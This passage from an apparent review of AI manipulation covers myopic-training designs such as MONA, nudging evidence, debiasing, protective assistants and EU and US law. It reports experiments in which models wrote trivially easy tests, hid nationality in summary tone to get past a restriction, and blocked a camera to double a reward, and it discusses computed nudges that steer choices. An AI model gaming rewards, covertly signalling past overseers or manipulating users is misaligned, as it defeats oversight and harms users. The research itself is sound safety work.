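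In one of their examples, an agent earns 10 points if it reaches an ice cream before it melts and 1 point if it arrives late. A person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. If the designers mark the person's position as delicate, the agent takes the long path, but it still takes the short path if the person falls in by accident. Similarly, our assistant can adapt to a user who has changed her mind for reasons other than the assistant's influence.

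They also tested the idea in the news-site simulation by Krueger and colleagues, where users become more interested in whatever they see. They marked users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the site, because earning loyalty through good service seemed fair. The new objective slowed the drift in interests but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Accuracy didn't noticeably fall, and training took less than 15 percent longer.

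The method would be harder to apply to real people than in a simulation. Designers would need a causal diagram of the user's mind and a way to observe that mind. Experiments alone can't reveal the quantity the method needs, except for effects within a single step, because it combines two versions of events that never happen together, such as the weekend the assistant planned and the state of mind the user would have had without the assistant. In a simulation, researchers can compute both.

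### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

In the example, the assistant gains from persuasion only because it gets credit on the first Saturday for a rating on the second. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), removes that credit. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores an action by the reward it earns now plus all later rewards. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must form this opinion without seeing what the action leads to.

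If the overseer expects next Saturday to go equally well either way, the hike scores higher, 6 points to 4. The overseer only needs to see no particular benefit in persuasion, even if they don't recognize it as manipulation. The method cuts every path from an action to later rewards, whether or not that path involves influencing the user's mind.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. They instructed it to program badly at first so that training had something to improve. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. Its programs did well on those tests but badly on better ones. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but wrote better programs.

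In the second setting, the same model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. It called a Welsh teacher's debts very low, but wrote that an English teacher with the same finances had "very little disposable income". With MONA, its decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it did about as well as possible without that information.

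The third setting was a grid world in which an agent could block a camera to collect a reward twice. The agent learned to do this under ordinary training but not under MONA. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, a 2026 reproduction, used the same setting to study approval that a system learns from data. The paper warns that MONA's protection may weaken as approval depends more on actual outcomes.

This happened in the 2025 experiments when Farquhar and colleagues based approval of a loan summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The trained model again learned to signal nationality covertly through the summary's tone. If our assistant's overseer waited to see how happy the user was on the second Saturday, the reward for persuasion would return in the same way.

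MONA also gives no protection within a single step. If the assistant can change the user's mind and collect her rating in one conversation, it still has an incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA therefore can't solve sycophancy, and that a system still has an incentive to mislead the overseer. This limitation is serious because most of the manipulation that researchers have observed in chatbots happens within a few replies.

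Another drawback of MONA is that it prevents a system from learning good strategies that no overseer would understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, which they consider weak enough for developers to notice and correct most problems.

The two tests with Gemini come closest to a trial on a large model, but neither involved a user whose mind the model could change. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested any of these designs on a large language model in conversation with people.

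### Hiding information about people

In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), Paul Christiano considers limiting what a system knows instead of what it gains. He asks whether developers could prevent the "human simulator" from the diamond example, which answers questions by predicting what people would believe, by hiding facts about people and the training process. With those facts hidden, our assistant would lack the information it needs to predict how persuasion would affect its user.

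Christiano concluded that hiding information about people from a system probably isn't a good solution. Anything people have made reveals something about how they think, and training a system to answer questions as people do may itself teach it how they see the world. He was also uneasy about a safety method that depends on keeping the same facts secret from increasingly capable systems. He preferred methods that would work even if the system had a good model of people, and would return to hiding information only if other approaches failed.

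Readers also discussed training a system so that a second model can't extract facts about people from its internal state. But the second model might learn those facts by itself. If developers limited the second model's abilities to prevent this, the system might hide the facts from it.

### Influence without an incentive

The most direct objection to the designs that change the reward is that none of them prevents accidental influence. Anthropic's coding agent strongly affected analysts' choices even though a coin flip determined which options it favoured. A user may likewise come to love television just because her assistant often suggests it on rainy days.

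Farquhar and colleagues (2022) reply that some things are easy to change on purpose but hard to change by accident, like a puzzle box that opens only if someone presses the right spots. Political beliefs may be fairly hard to change by accident, because people already face influences in many directions. But the reply fails if the content a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalize them. In that case, developers could add a penalty on preference shifts, like the one Carroll and colleagues tested.

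Predicting the user's default wishes also requires a good human model. In the news-site simulation, Farquhar and colleagues tried three defaults: users' initial interests, an assumed natural drift, and the interests users would have developed under random recommendations. All three reduced the drift by similar amounts, so accurate prediction mattered less there than one might expect. Real people are much harder to predict, and an assistant that searches for the best plan will tend to find plans that the model overrates. These errors make the assistant's plans worse, but they don't give it a reason to change the real user, unless the model keeps learning from people the assistant has influenced.

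### Knowledge that stays in the network

A single neural network probably can't separate its knowledge for inferring people's wishes from its knowledge for influencing them, since both tasks use the same predictions. The designs that change the reward don't require this separation, because they leave the network's knowledge intact and remove the reward for using it to influence wishes. This answers the objection for training.

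MONA doesn't help if the system learned from human text how to manipulate people, or if someone later retrains or instructs it to do so. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates. A system that keeps its human model is also close in design to one that manipulates people, which was one of Kumar and Garrabrant's reasons for avoiding human models.

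Researchers have had some success in separating acceptable from unacceptable influence inside a language model, though they studied the user's influence on the model rather than the reverse. *Resist and Update* (2026) compares a model's internal state under pressure to misreport with its state without that pressure, then adjusts the parts that carry the answer towards the state without pressure. In three model families, this reduced the effect of pressure while still letting the models respond to real evidence. A similar method for an assistant's influence on its user would have to identify the parts of the model that carry that influence, which may be harder.

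### Advice that changes minds

Useful advice also works by changing people's minds. Suppose a storm is coming and the user plans to hike. If the designers mark her whole mind as delicate, the assistant's reward depends on what she would do if she hadn't heard its warning, so warning her does not increase its reward.

One reply is to mark her preferences as delicate but not her beliefs about facts. The assistant would then get credit for the warning but not for making her love television. But it could also gain by falsely telling her that every trail is closed, which would make her happier to stay in. This matters because chatbots persuade people mainly with factual claims. Designers would therefore have to reward accuracy separately, but accuracy is at least easier to check than whether a change in someone's preferences was good for them.

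MONA handles the warning more easily, because an overseer can see its value in advance and approve it. The overseer can also reject a campaign for television, unless the assistant's explanation of why she needs a rest is too convincing.

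## Can models of human bias be used to protect people?

Yes, but the average benefits look smaller than early studies suggested, and some of the largest benefits come from simple changes such as a new default. Designers can present options in ways that make mistakes rarer, teach people to avoid them, or build assistants that step in when one seems likely. Two experiments described earlier used learned models of people for such purposes. One altered explanations to improve decisions, and the other rewarded an adversary in a trust game for fairness.

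### How well do nudges work?

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined more than 200 studies of nudges, with over two million participants. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations (0.45 in the paper's first version). If outcomes follow a normal distribution, the average nudged person did more of the encouraged behaviour than about 67 percent of people without the nudge.

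Studies that find no effect often remain unpublished, which makes the average published effect too high. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data with a method that combines several models of publication bias.

| Kind of nudge | Average effect, in standard deviations | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Information, such as comparing a household's energy use with its neighbours' | 0.25 | 0.00 |
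| Structure of the choice, such as a default | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Help with carrying out intentions, such as a reminder | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 |

The corrected average for all nudges could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.14. It rose to 0.11 when Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study. They also found that effects varied between nudges in every area except finance, so some nudges may work well even if the average one doesn't.

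A better way to deal with missing results is to use a set of trials with none missing. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained the records of two large American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science in government, for *RCTs to scale*. In 126 trials with 23 million people, nudges raised the share of people who took the encouraged action by 1.4 percentage points on average. In similar trials published in academic journals, the average increase was 8.7 points.

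DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of this gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. The 2020 version of their paper, *RCTs to Scale*, reports that a typical nudge in the academic trials reached 484 people, too few to reliably detect an effect smaller than 6.3 points. In a trial of that size, an estimated effect must be at least about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 1.4 points, any significant estimate is at least three times the true effect. A typical nudge in the government trials reached about 10,000 people, so an estimate of about 0.6 points was enough to be significant.

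Researchers can also overestimate a nudge by measuring its effect too narrowly. *Scaling Nudges* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studied text messages from a Californian health system that reminded patients to get a Covid-19 vaccine. Within four weeks, the reminders raised the share of patients vaccinated at that health system by 2.8 percentage points. The share vaccinated anywhere in California rose by only 1.0 point, and after eight weeks the increase was 0.05 points, which was not statistically significant. The reminders had mostly changed where and when people got vaccinated. Earlier vaccination can still matter in a pandemic, but it is a different benefit from persuading someone who would have gone without.

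The larger dispute is about whether an average across all nudges means anything. Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, point out that the largest effect on food choices in the data, 3.08 standard deviations, comes from a study in which a cafeteria served larger portions of pasta and customers ate more. Barbara Rolls, who worked on that study, doesn't consider it a nudge. According to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), the figure is so large partly because many customers finished their plates, so the amounts they ate barely varied. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.8.

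Replication Index also criticizes the correction for assuming that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If the centre of that curve is near zero, almost half of all nudges must backfire, and since about 91 percent of the published effects are positive, most of those failures must be missing from the literature. The published results could also mean that most nudges help slightly and a few help a lot. A method that uses only the positive results and doesn't assume symmetry estimates their average effect at 0.37, with a plausible range from 0.14 to 0.60.

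Someone designing a letter or an email should probably expect an effect closer to the 1.4 percentage points in the government trials. These trials are a poor guide to the effect of defaults, because DellaVigna and Linos excluded defaults from the comparison. Automatic enrolment, which is a default, raised participation in the pension plan described earlier by almost 37 percentage points.

### Computing the best nudge

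Designers usually choose nudges by intuition and then test them. In *Optimal nudging*, Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020) instead compute them from a model of limited attention. In their model, thinking consists of small steps that each take effort. A person continues as long as the next step seems worth the effort, then chooses the option that looks best. A nudge makes some of the steps easier, for example by displaying one fact prominently and leaving another in the small print.

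Let $\theta$ be the true values of the options and $\tilde{M}$ a version of the decision in which some steps are cheaper. The program searches for the version that scores highest on an objective $f$:

$$\tilde{M}^* = \arg\max_{\tilde{M}} f(\tilde{M};\theta)$$

Callaway and colleagues describe three objectives: the probability that the person picks a target option, the value of what the person picks, and that value minus the effort of choosing. They call all three trivial to implement. With the first objective, the program would make the target's strengths and the other options' weaknesses easy to see, much as Li's shopping assistant did when it asked one-sided questions.

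They tested the third objective on 150 people, who repeatedly chose among six gambles. Each gamble had three possible payoffs, some of them hidden, and people could spend points to reveal them. In some rounds the program gave a discount on revealing the payoffs it had selected as most useful, and in others it gave the same total discount on random ones. With the selected discounts, people earned 89.7 points a round, compared with 81.6 with the random ones, and spent slightly fewer points on revealing payoffs.

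The program had access to every hidden payoff, and the points defined which choice was best. A real adviser with that much information could simply recommend the best option. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that outside the laboratory they would have to infer how people think from their behaviour, but they expect that even a very simplified model could produce helpful nudges. Their later paper, *Optimal nudging for cognitively bounded agents* (2023), applies the same approach to defaults, suggested alternatives and highlighted information. In this task, the computed nudges improved decisions more than intuitive rules did, whereas an entry based on a psychological hunch won the dynamic track of the Choice Engineering Competition.

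### Teaching people to decide better

*Nudging and Boosting* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017) distinguishes nudges, which steer a particular decision, from boosts, which improve a person's own skill at deciding. A nudge such as a default affects people only while it is in place, but the skill a boost teaches should remain after the lesson ends. A boost also can't work in secret, because people have to cooperate to learn.

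*Boosting* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2025) gives an example from medicine. Ten percent of a clinic's walk-in patients have sepsis. Of those with sepsis, 80 percent have certain symptoms, and so do 10 percent of the others. People find it hard to work out from these percentages how likely a patient with the symptoms is to have sepsis, so the training teaches them to imagine 100 patients. Ten have sepsis, and eight of these have the symptoms. Of the other 90, nine have the symptoms. So 8 of the 17 patients with the symptoms, or 47 percent, have sepsis.

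Training can also reduce other biases. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues had people either play a computer game or watch a video about three biases, which included confirmation bias in one experiment and anchoring in another. The games, which gave players practice and personal feedback, reduced each bias by at least 32 percent immediately and at least 24 percent two months or more later. The videos reduced each bias by about 19 percent or more at both times.

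A bias test given soon after training may remind people of what they learned, so it matters whether they also use the skill without a reminder. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge tested this in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019). Graduate students solved a business case either before or after training against confirmation bias, without being told the two were connected. Those who trained first were less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the case's initial hypothesis.

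A learned or computed model of good decision-making can also help with the teaching. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (2022), Callaway, Jain and colleagues had people plan routes in a game where early rewards were a poor guide to later ones. An algorithm found that the best strategy for someone with limited time to think was to look at the possible destinations first and work backwards. People whom an automated tutor then corrected as they planned improved more than people who learned by conventional methods, kept the benefit over time and did better on a harder task. Because the tutor's model described how to plan well, it would be much harder to use against a learner than a list of the learner's weaknesses.

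None of this shows that boosts generally work better than nudges. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 earlier reviews of incentives, nudges and boosts. The average effect was 0.173 standard deviations before correcting for publication bias and 0.063 after. Herzog and Hertwig note that boosts help only people who are able and motivated to learn. A business that profits from a bias also has a reason not to teach people to overcome it.

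Some boosts teach people to nudge themselves. Herzog and Hertwig describe an app called one sec, which lets users list apps they want to use less. When a user tries to open one of them, one sec makes them wait a few seconds and decide whether to continue. After six weeks, users opened the listed apps 57 percent less and were more satisfied with their use of social media.

### Assistants that step in

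The app responds to every attempt in the same way, but an AI assistant could respond to the particular mistake. Gulati and colleagues propose systems that detect a person's biases and help to correct them. For example, a shopper may prefer a product because the shop has deliberately placed a worse one, called a decoy, beside it. Gulati and colleagues ask whether AI systems could learn to identify decoys, and also to place them.

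The best-known evidence on correcting beliefs comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average and had not risen again two months later. A professional fact-checker rated over 99 percent of a sample of the model's claims as true.

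Later experiments by members of the same team suggest why this works. The conversations had a similar effect when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, but lost most of it when the assistant had to argue without facts or evidence. This fits the finding that chatbots persuade people mainly by making many factual claims. The assistant had to know which evidence each person found convincing, but it didn't need a model of the biases behind their belief.

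Warnings may be less effective than counterarguments. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple kind of warning. Most people believed the labels, but policy messages changed their opinions just as much with a label as without one. The labels only identified the source, so a warning that explained what was wrong with an argument might work better.

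Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice. Gulati and colleagues describe work by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who tested designs such as asking people to decide for themselves before seeing an AI system's answer. These designs reduced overreliance on wrong answers, but people gave the lowest ratings to the ones that reduced it most. Training a protective assistant on users' approval might therefore teach it to stop protecting them.

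### Who decides what counts as a mistake?

An assistant might see that a user keeps all her savings in cash, attribute this to status quo bias and steer her towards shares, even though she is about to buy a house. Critics of nudging object that whoever designs the system decides what is good for other people. Herzog and Hertwig add that many supposed biases are useful rules of thumb. With little data, simple rules can predict at least as well as complicated methods, so an assistant that corrects every departure from textbook rationality could make some decisions worse.

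Defenders of nudging reply that nudges should be judged by what people say they want. Callaway and colleagues cite a study in which 68 percent of participants in workplace pension plans said they were saving too little. For these people, a nudge to save more serves a goal they already have.

There is also some evidence that nudges rarely push people into things they don't want. Saccardo and colleagues found that nudges had smaller effects in groups with little initial motivation, such as patients who hadn't had a recent flu vaccine. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), a review, concludes that susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether the person already wanted the option. But Saccardo and colleagues' trials didn't include changes of default, and more than a third of the employees in the pension example would have followed whichever default the firm set.

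Reijula and Hertwig (2020), in *The citizen choice architect*, propose letting people choose their own nudges. A user of the app one sec, for example, decides which apps are a problem and can remove the delay at any time. This answers the objection of paternalism better than the other replies do, but a person's own wishes can still conflict. A smoker who wants to quit may set up a delay in the morning and switch it off at night. An assistant that refuses to switch it off favors the smoker's morning preference over the later one.

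Herzog and Hertwig consider nudging questionable when people's goals are uncertain or differ widely. An assistant could follow the same rule by asking about the savings before trying to move them. This takes more of the user's time, but it lets her correct the assistant's model before the assistant acts on it.

### Does help have to be hidden?

Susser and colleagues consider hidden influence manipulation even when it helps, as Li and Yin's altered explanations did. The same objection applies to an assistant that reorders a menu without telling its user, so that the user eats better.

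Defenders of nudges can answer that most don't need to be secret. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, telling people about a nudge doesn't change how susceptible they are to it. An assistant could therefore say "I put the salads first because you asked me to help you eat less" and lose little of the effect. If a nudge stops working once people know about it, that is a good reason not to use it. Herzog and Hertwig also treat a need for secrecy as a warning sign.

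However, the same evidence weakens the case for disclosure as a defence against exploitation. If people follow a helpful default after reading what it is for, they may also follow a harmful one after reading a notice about it. Disclosing an influence is more honest than hiding it, but protecting people may require removing it.

### Could the guardian become a target?

An assistant that can predict when its user will give in to temptation has the information a manipulator would want. A thief could copy that information, or an advertiser could pay for access to it. A new owner could also change the assistant's objective from the value of the user's choice to the probability that the user picks a sponsored product, and Callaway and colleagues' method would need no other change.

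Protective tools can reduce the risk of misuse by storing less about their users. The app that delays other apps needs only a short list chosen by the user, which reveals some temptations but not how to exploit them. A tool can spot a decoy or a fake countdown using a model of people in general, without recording how its user responds to them. Boosts, which teach people skills, can leave even less data stored, because the person keeps the skill and the teacher can delete the records after the lesson.

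These answers work less well for an assistant that has to know its user to help, such as one that manages a budget or supports someone with a gambling problem. Its developers could keep the data on the user's device and take no money from sellers. Both measures make misuse harder, but the user still has to trust whoever supplies the software updates.

### Does accuracy help defenders as much as attackers?

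In the earlier example with two plans, a seller of plan B needed to know only that customers tend to keep the default. A protective assistant sometimes needs to know no more than that. Suppose half the customers prefer A and half prefer B, with the same strength of preference and the same bias as before ($u=1$ or $u=-1$, and $b=2$). The assistant can remove the preselection or preselect the plan it believes the customer wants.

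| Presentation | Wrong choices by customers who want A | Wrong choices by customers who want B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller preselects B | 73% | 5% | 39% |
| The assistant removes the preselection | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| The assistant preselects its guess, which is right 60% of the time | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| The assistant preselects its guess, which is right 90% of the time | 12% | 12% | 12% |

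An assistant can remove the preselection without knowing what anyone wants. Choosing a default for each customer does better than leaving the choice neutral only if the assistant guesses their wishes correctly more than about 68 percent of the time. Defenders therefore gain more from accuracy than this seller does, but they can also lose more by trusting a poor model.

Warnings must be even more accurate, because most messages are honest. Suppose 1 percent of the messages a person receives are manipulative, and an assistant detects 90 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 messages, it correctly flags 9 and wrongly flags about 50, so only 15 percent of its warnings are right. Users would probably learn to ignore them. If the assistant flagged only 0.5 percent of honest messages, about 64 percent of its warnings would be right. A manipulator can usually tolerate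 many more failures, since a failed message costs almost nothing to send.

Defenders may have an advantage when the dispute is about facts. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had GPT-4o argue either for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. GPT-4o raised belief in the theories about as much as it lowered it. But when the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting them. A manipulator wouldn't give the model that instruction, but the company that supplies the model could build it in.

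## What do laws and company safety policies restrict?

Laws mostly restrict how businesses use their knowledge of people's weaknesses, and some apply only if the result is seriously harmful. None of the main EU or US rules bans building or sharing an accurate bias model in itself.

Suppose an online shop's assistant has learned to tell from a customer's typing and past purchases when she is tired and impulsive. It saves its most expensive suggestions for those times, and she spends an extra €40 a month as a result. A law could restrict what the shop knows about her tiredness, its aim of profiting from it, its timing of the suggestions, or the harm to her.

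| Rule | What it mainly restricts | Does it cover the assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | Techniques that cause significant harm | Probably not, because her loss is too small |
| EU AI Act, ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | Harmful use of certain listed weaknesses | No, because tiredness isn't listed |
| EU Digital Services Act, rule on interfaces | Techniques | Almost certainly not, because consumer law already covers sales |
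| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Techniques likely to distort purchases | Quite possibly |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Knowledge about identifiable people | Yes, but it may allow the profiling |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Deception and substantial harm | Possibly |
| Proposed EU Digital Fairness Act | Techniques | Probably, if it becomes law |

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

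Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since February 2025. Breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- Someone puts an AI system on the EU market or uses it there.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
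- This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how it interprets each condition, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning. According to them, "purposefully" doesn't require that anyone intended the manipulation. They mention systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or by gaming human feedback. The shop therefore couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody had programmed the assistant to wait for evenings when customers were tired. But a provider that took suitable precautions is not in breach if the manipulation is merely incidental.

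In one of the guidelines' examples, an advertising system secretly infers people's emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. The European Commission calls this manipulation, and the assistant is very similar, so it probably meets the condition about techniques.

Distortion is harder to prove. Authorities normally consider how the average member of the targeted group would respond, but they can examine a single person's case if the manipulation is highly personalised. They can act before the manipulation has worked if the evidence shows that it is likely to work.

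Suppose customers accept 30 percent of the assistant's suggestions on evenings when they are tired and 10 percent at other times. If the shop had randomised when it made suggestions, an authority could use its records to check whether timing causes the difference. The authority still could not conclude that tiredness had impaired anyone's decision, because people may have more time to shop in the evening. Like a value-learning system, it has to tell whether a choice was a mistake or what the person wanted. Knowing how many customers returned their purchases the next day would help.

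The biggest obstacle to applying the ban is that it requires significant harm, which can be physical, psychological or financial. The guidelines take into account how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, but each individual must also be significantly affected. If the assistant took €40 a month from each of a million customers, they would lose €480 million a year in total, but the ban might not apply because each would lose only €480. It could apply if the assistant drove customers into serious debt and the shop should have foreseen this.

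The harm condition also allows hidden influence that helps people. Under the guidelines, a therapeutic chatbot can use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the health benefit outweighs the temporary discomfort of quitting. Susser and colleagues would still call this manipulation if users didn't know about the techniques.

### The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit weaknesses due to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. Authorities must again show material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but they don't have to show that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains that people in these groups are already less able to protect themselves.

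The guidelines say that loneliness is not covered, because anyone can be lonely. The same reasoning excludes ordinary tiredness in the evening. But if the assistant learned that a customer was deep in debt and pushed expensive loans on her, that could be covered, because the guidelines count over-indebtedness as a specific economic situation. Exploiting loneliness or tiredness can still fall under the ban on manipulation if it meets the other conditions.

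### Interfaces, consumers and personal data

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, even if they cause no significant harm. But Article 25 applies only to online platforms, and not to practices that consumer or data protection law already covers, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. It therefore doesn't apply to a shop that sells only its own goods, which isn't a platform, or to how a marketplace sells to the public, which consumer law already covers.

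That law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, is probably the strongest existing EU rule against the assistant. A practice only has to be likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and the harm doesn't have to be significant. In 2024 the Court of Justice clarified that cognitive biases may impair even an average consumer's decisions. Authorities still have to show that each practice is unfair. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) argues that these complex assessments have done little to stop dark patterns.

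The GDPR comes closer to restricting knowledge. A company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to process data about an identifiable person, and people can object to profiling for direct marketing. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health data. The shop's record of when this customer is tired is personal data, so she could demand that the shop stop using it for marketing. A general model of how people shop when tired, trained on anonymous data, would fall outside the GDPR.

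Consumer law also requires traders to tell customers when an automated system has personalised a price, according to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series Topic 3 Personalized Advertising and Pricing*. The assistant could avoid this duty by keeping its prices the same and varying only the timing of its suggestions.

The AI Act also bans some kinds of inference about people, such as using biometric data to deduce their political opinions or sexual orientation. The ban most relevant to models of human bias stops employers and schools from using AI systems to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Shops may still infer their customers' emotions, subject to other rules.

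### US law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices, whether or not they involve AI. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In the Amazon case, the FTC used this law together with a more specific one on online subscriptions.

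The assistant would probably be deceptive if it claimed to recommend whatever was best for the customer. Without that claim, the FTC would have to argue that the timing was unfair. The FTC has long held that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so losses too small for the AI Act might be enough here. The shop could reply that customers can avoid the harm by closing the app. The FTC could answer that customers who don't know about the timing have no reason to close it.

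### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the directive predates the data and attention economy. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, and the new rules would not apply until a year after they enter into force.

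Article 10 of the proposal would ban every trader from using deceptive and manipulative interfaces, which would close the gap in the Digital Services Act. It would also ban ten specific dark patterns outright, such as fake notifications. Holding suggestions until evenings when a user is tired doesn't obviously match any of the ten that commentators have described, but it would probably fall under the general ban. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover for the most widespread breaches.

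The proposal also changes who counts as vulnerable. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the proposal's recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from age or disability. But the circumstance must be "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Being tired in the evening may not qualify, even though Domínguez de Olazábal includes exhaustion among the situations that change how people respond to commercial pressure.

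The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban advertising based on profiling only when it targets minors or uses sensitive data. This is narrower than the Commission's earlier plans. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025) reports that the consultation covered advertising that exploits "personal problems, financial challenges or negative mental states". According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the option the Commission preferred in its impact assessment included a ban on advertising that exploits vulnerabilities in general.

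Another article would ban harmful personalised prices when a trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that a customer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect more data to find out. This protects privacy, but it could give traders a reason not to check. A system that learns by trial and error may learn only that a customer buys more when it quotes higher prices for certain products at eleven at night, and never record that she is vulnerable.

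### Company policies

AI companies' safety frameworks focus mainly on the most dangerous things a model could do. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework. A model reaches this threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. A shopping assistant that slightly increases sales is far below this threshold.

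In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its safety framework tracks. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Anthropic's 2025 framework also had no threshold for persuasion. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic instead instructs the model not to use persuasion techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Businesses that build on Claude may not direct it to manipulate users against the users' interests.

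Such a rule would probably stop Claude from inventing a deadline to rush a tired customer. It would be much less effective if the shop used a separate program to choose when to make the pitch and asked Claude only for an honest product description, because Claude wouldn't know the customer was tired and would have no reason to refuse.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all signed it, so OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to assess manipulation even though their own 2025 frameworks did not track it. The code addresses influence on large populations or important decision-makers, so it wouldn't cover the shop either.

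### Should the law restrict the models or the data?

Researchers can build bias models quite freely. The AI Act doesn't apply to research and development before a system reaches the market, and the guidelines explicitly permit research into how people respond to subliminal or deceptive AI. This exemption doesn't cover tests on the public in real-world conditions. The bans also apply to open-source systems, but a model that only predicts errors isn't using a manipulative technique on anyone, so researchers can generally share one as long as it doesn't reveal personal data.

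One argument for stricter rules is that misuse is hard to detect. The customer sees an ordinary suggestion, and only the shop has the records that would reveal the timing. A company can also collect data for a helpful purpose and later change the objective, as in the earlier example of a protective assistant with a new owner.

Domínguez de Olazábal argues that EU law leaves too much to users. For features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, the proposed act would mainly require companies to let users turn them off. The Commission considered requiring them to be off by default but rejected this, partly to avoid disrupting business models. In the Commission's consultation, 58 percent of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in.

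BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a checklist from the European consumer organisation, puts the financial harm from unfair digital practices at €7.9 billion a year or more. The Commission estimates that its proposal could prevent €13.7 billion a year in losses, including wasted time. Neither figure separates harm that depends on learned models of people from harm caused by fixed tricks such as a hidden cancel button.

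Industry groups argue that the EU already has enough rules. In DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a joint letter sent before the proposal came out, business associations complained that the plans contradicted the EU's promises of simplification and competitiveness. CIPL (2026), a privacy think tank with corporate members, warns that rules based on categories of vulnerability would overlap with the GDPR and the Digital Services Act and create legal uncertainty. They would overlap for health data and children, but much less for tiredness, which neither law specifically covers.

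A stronger objection is that restrictions would also block helpful uses. The guidelines approve of systems that detect when drivers are drowsy and tell them to rest. A shopping assistant that detects when its user is tired could likewise suggest waiting until morning to buy an expensive coat.

A ban on accurate bias models would also be hard to enforce, because such models take little computing power to train, as Oh and Gobet found. It might achieve little, because steering people's choices often works with a crude model or none.

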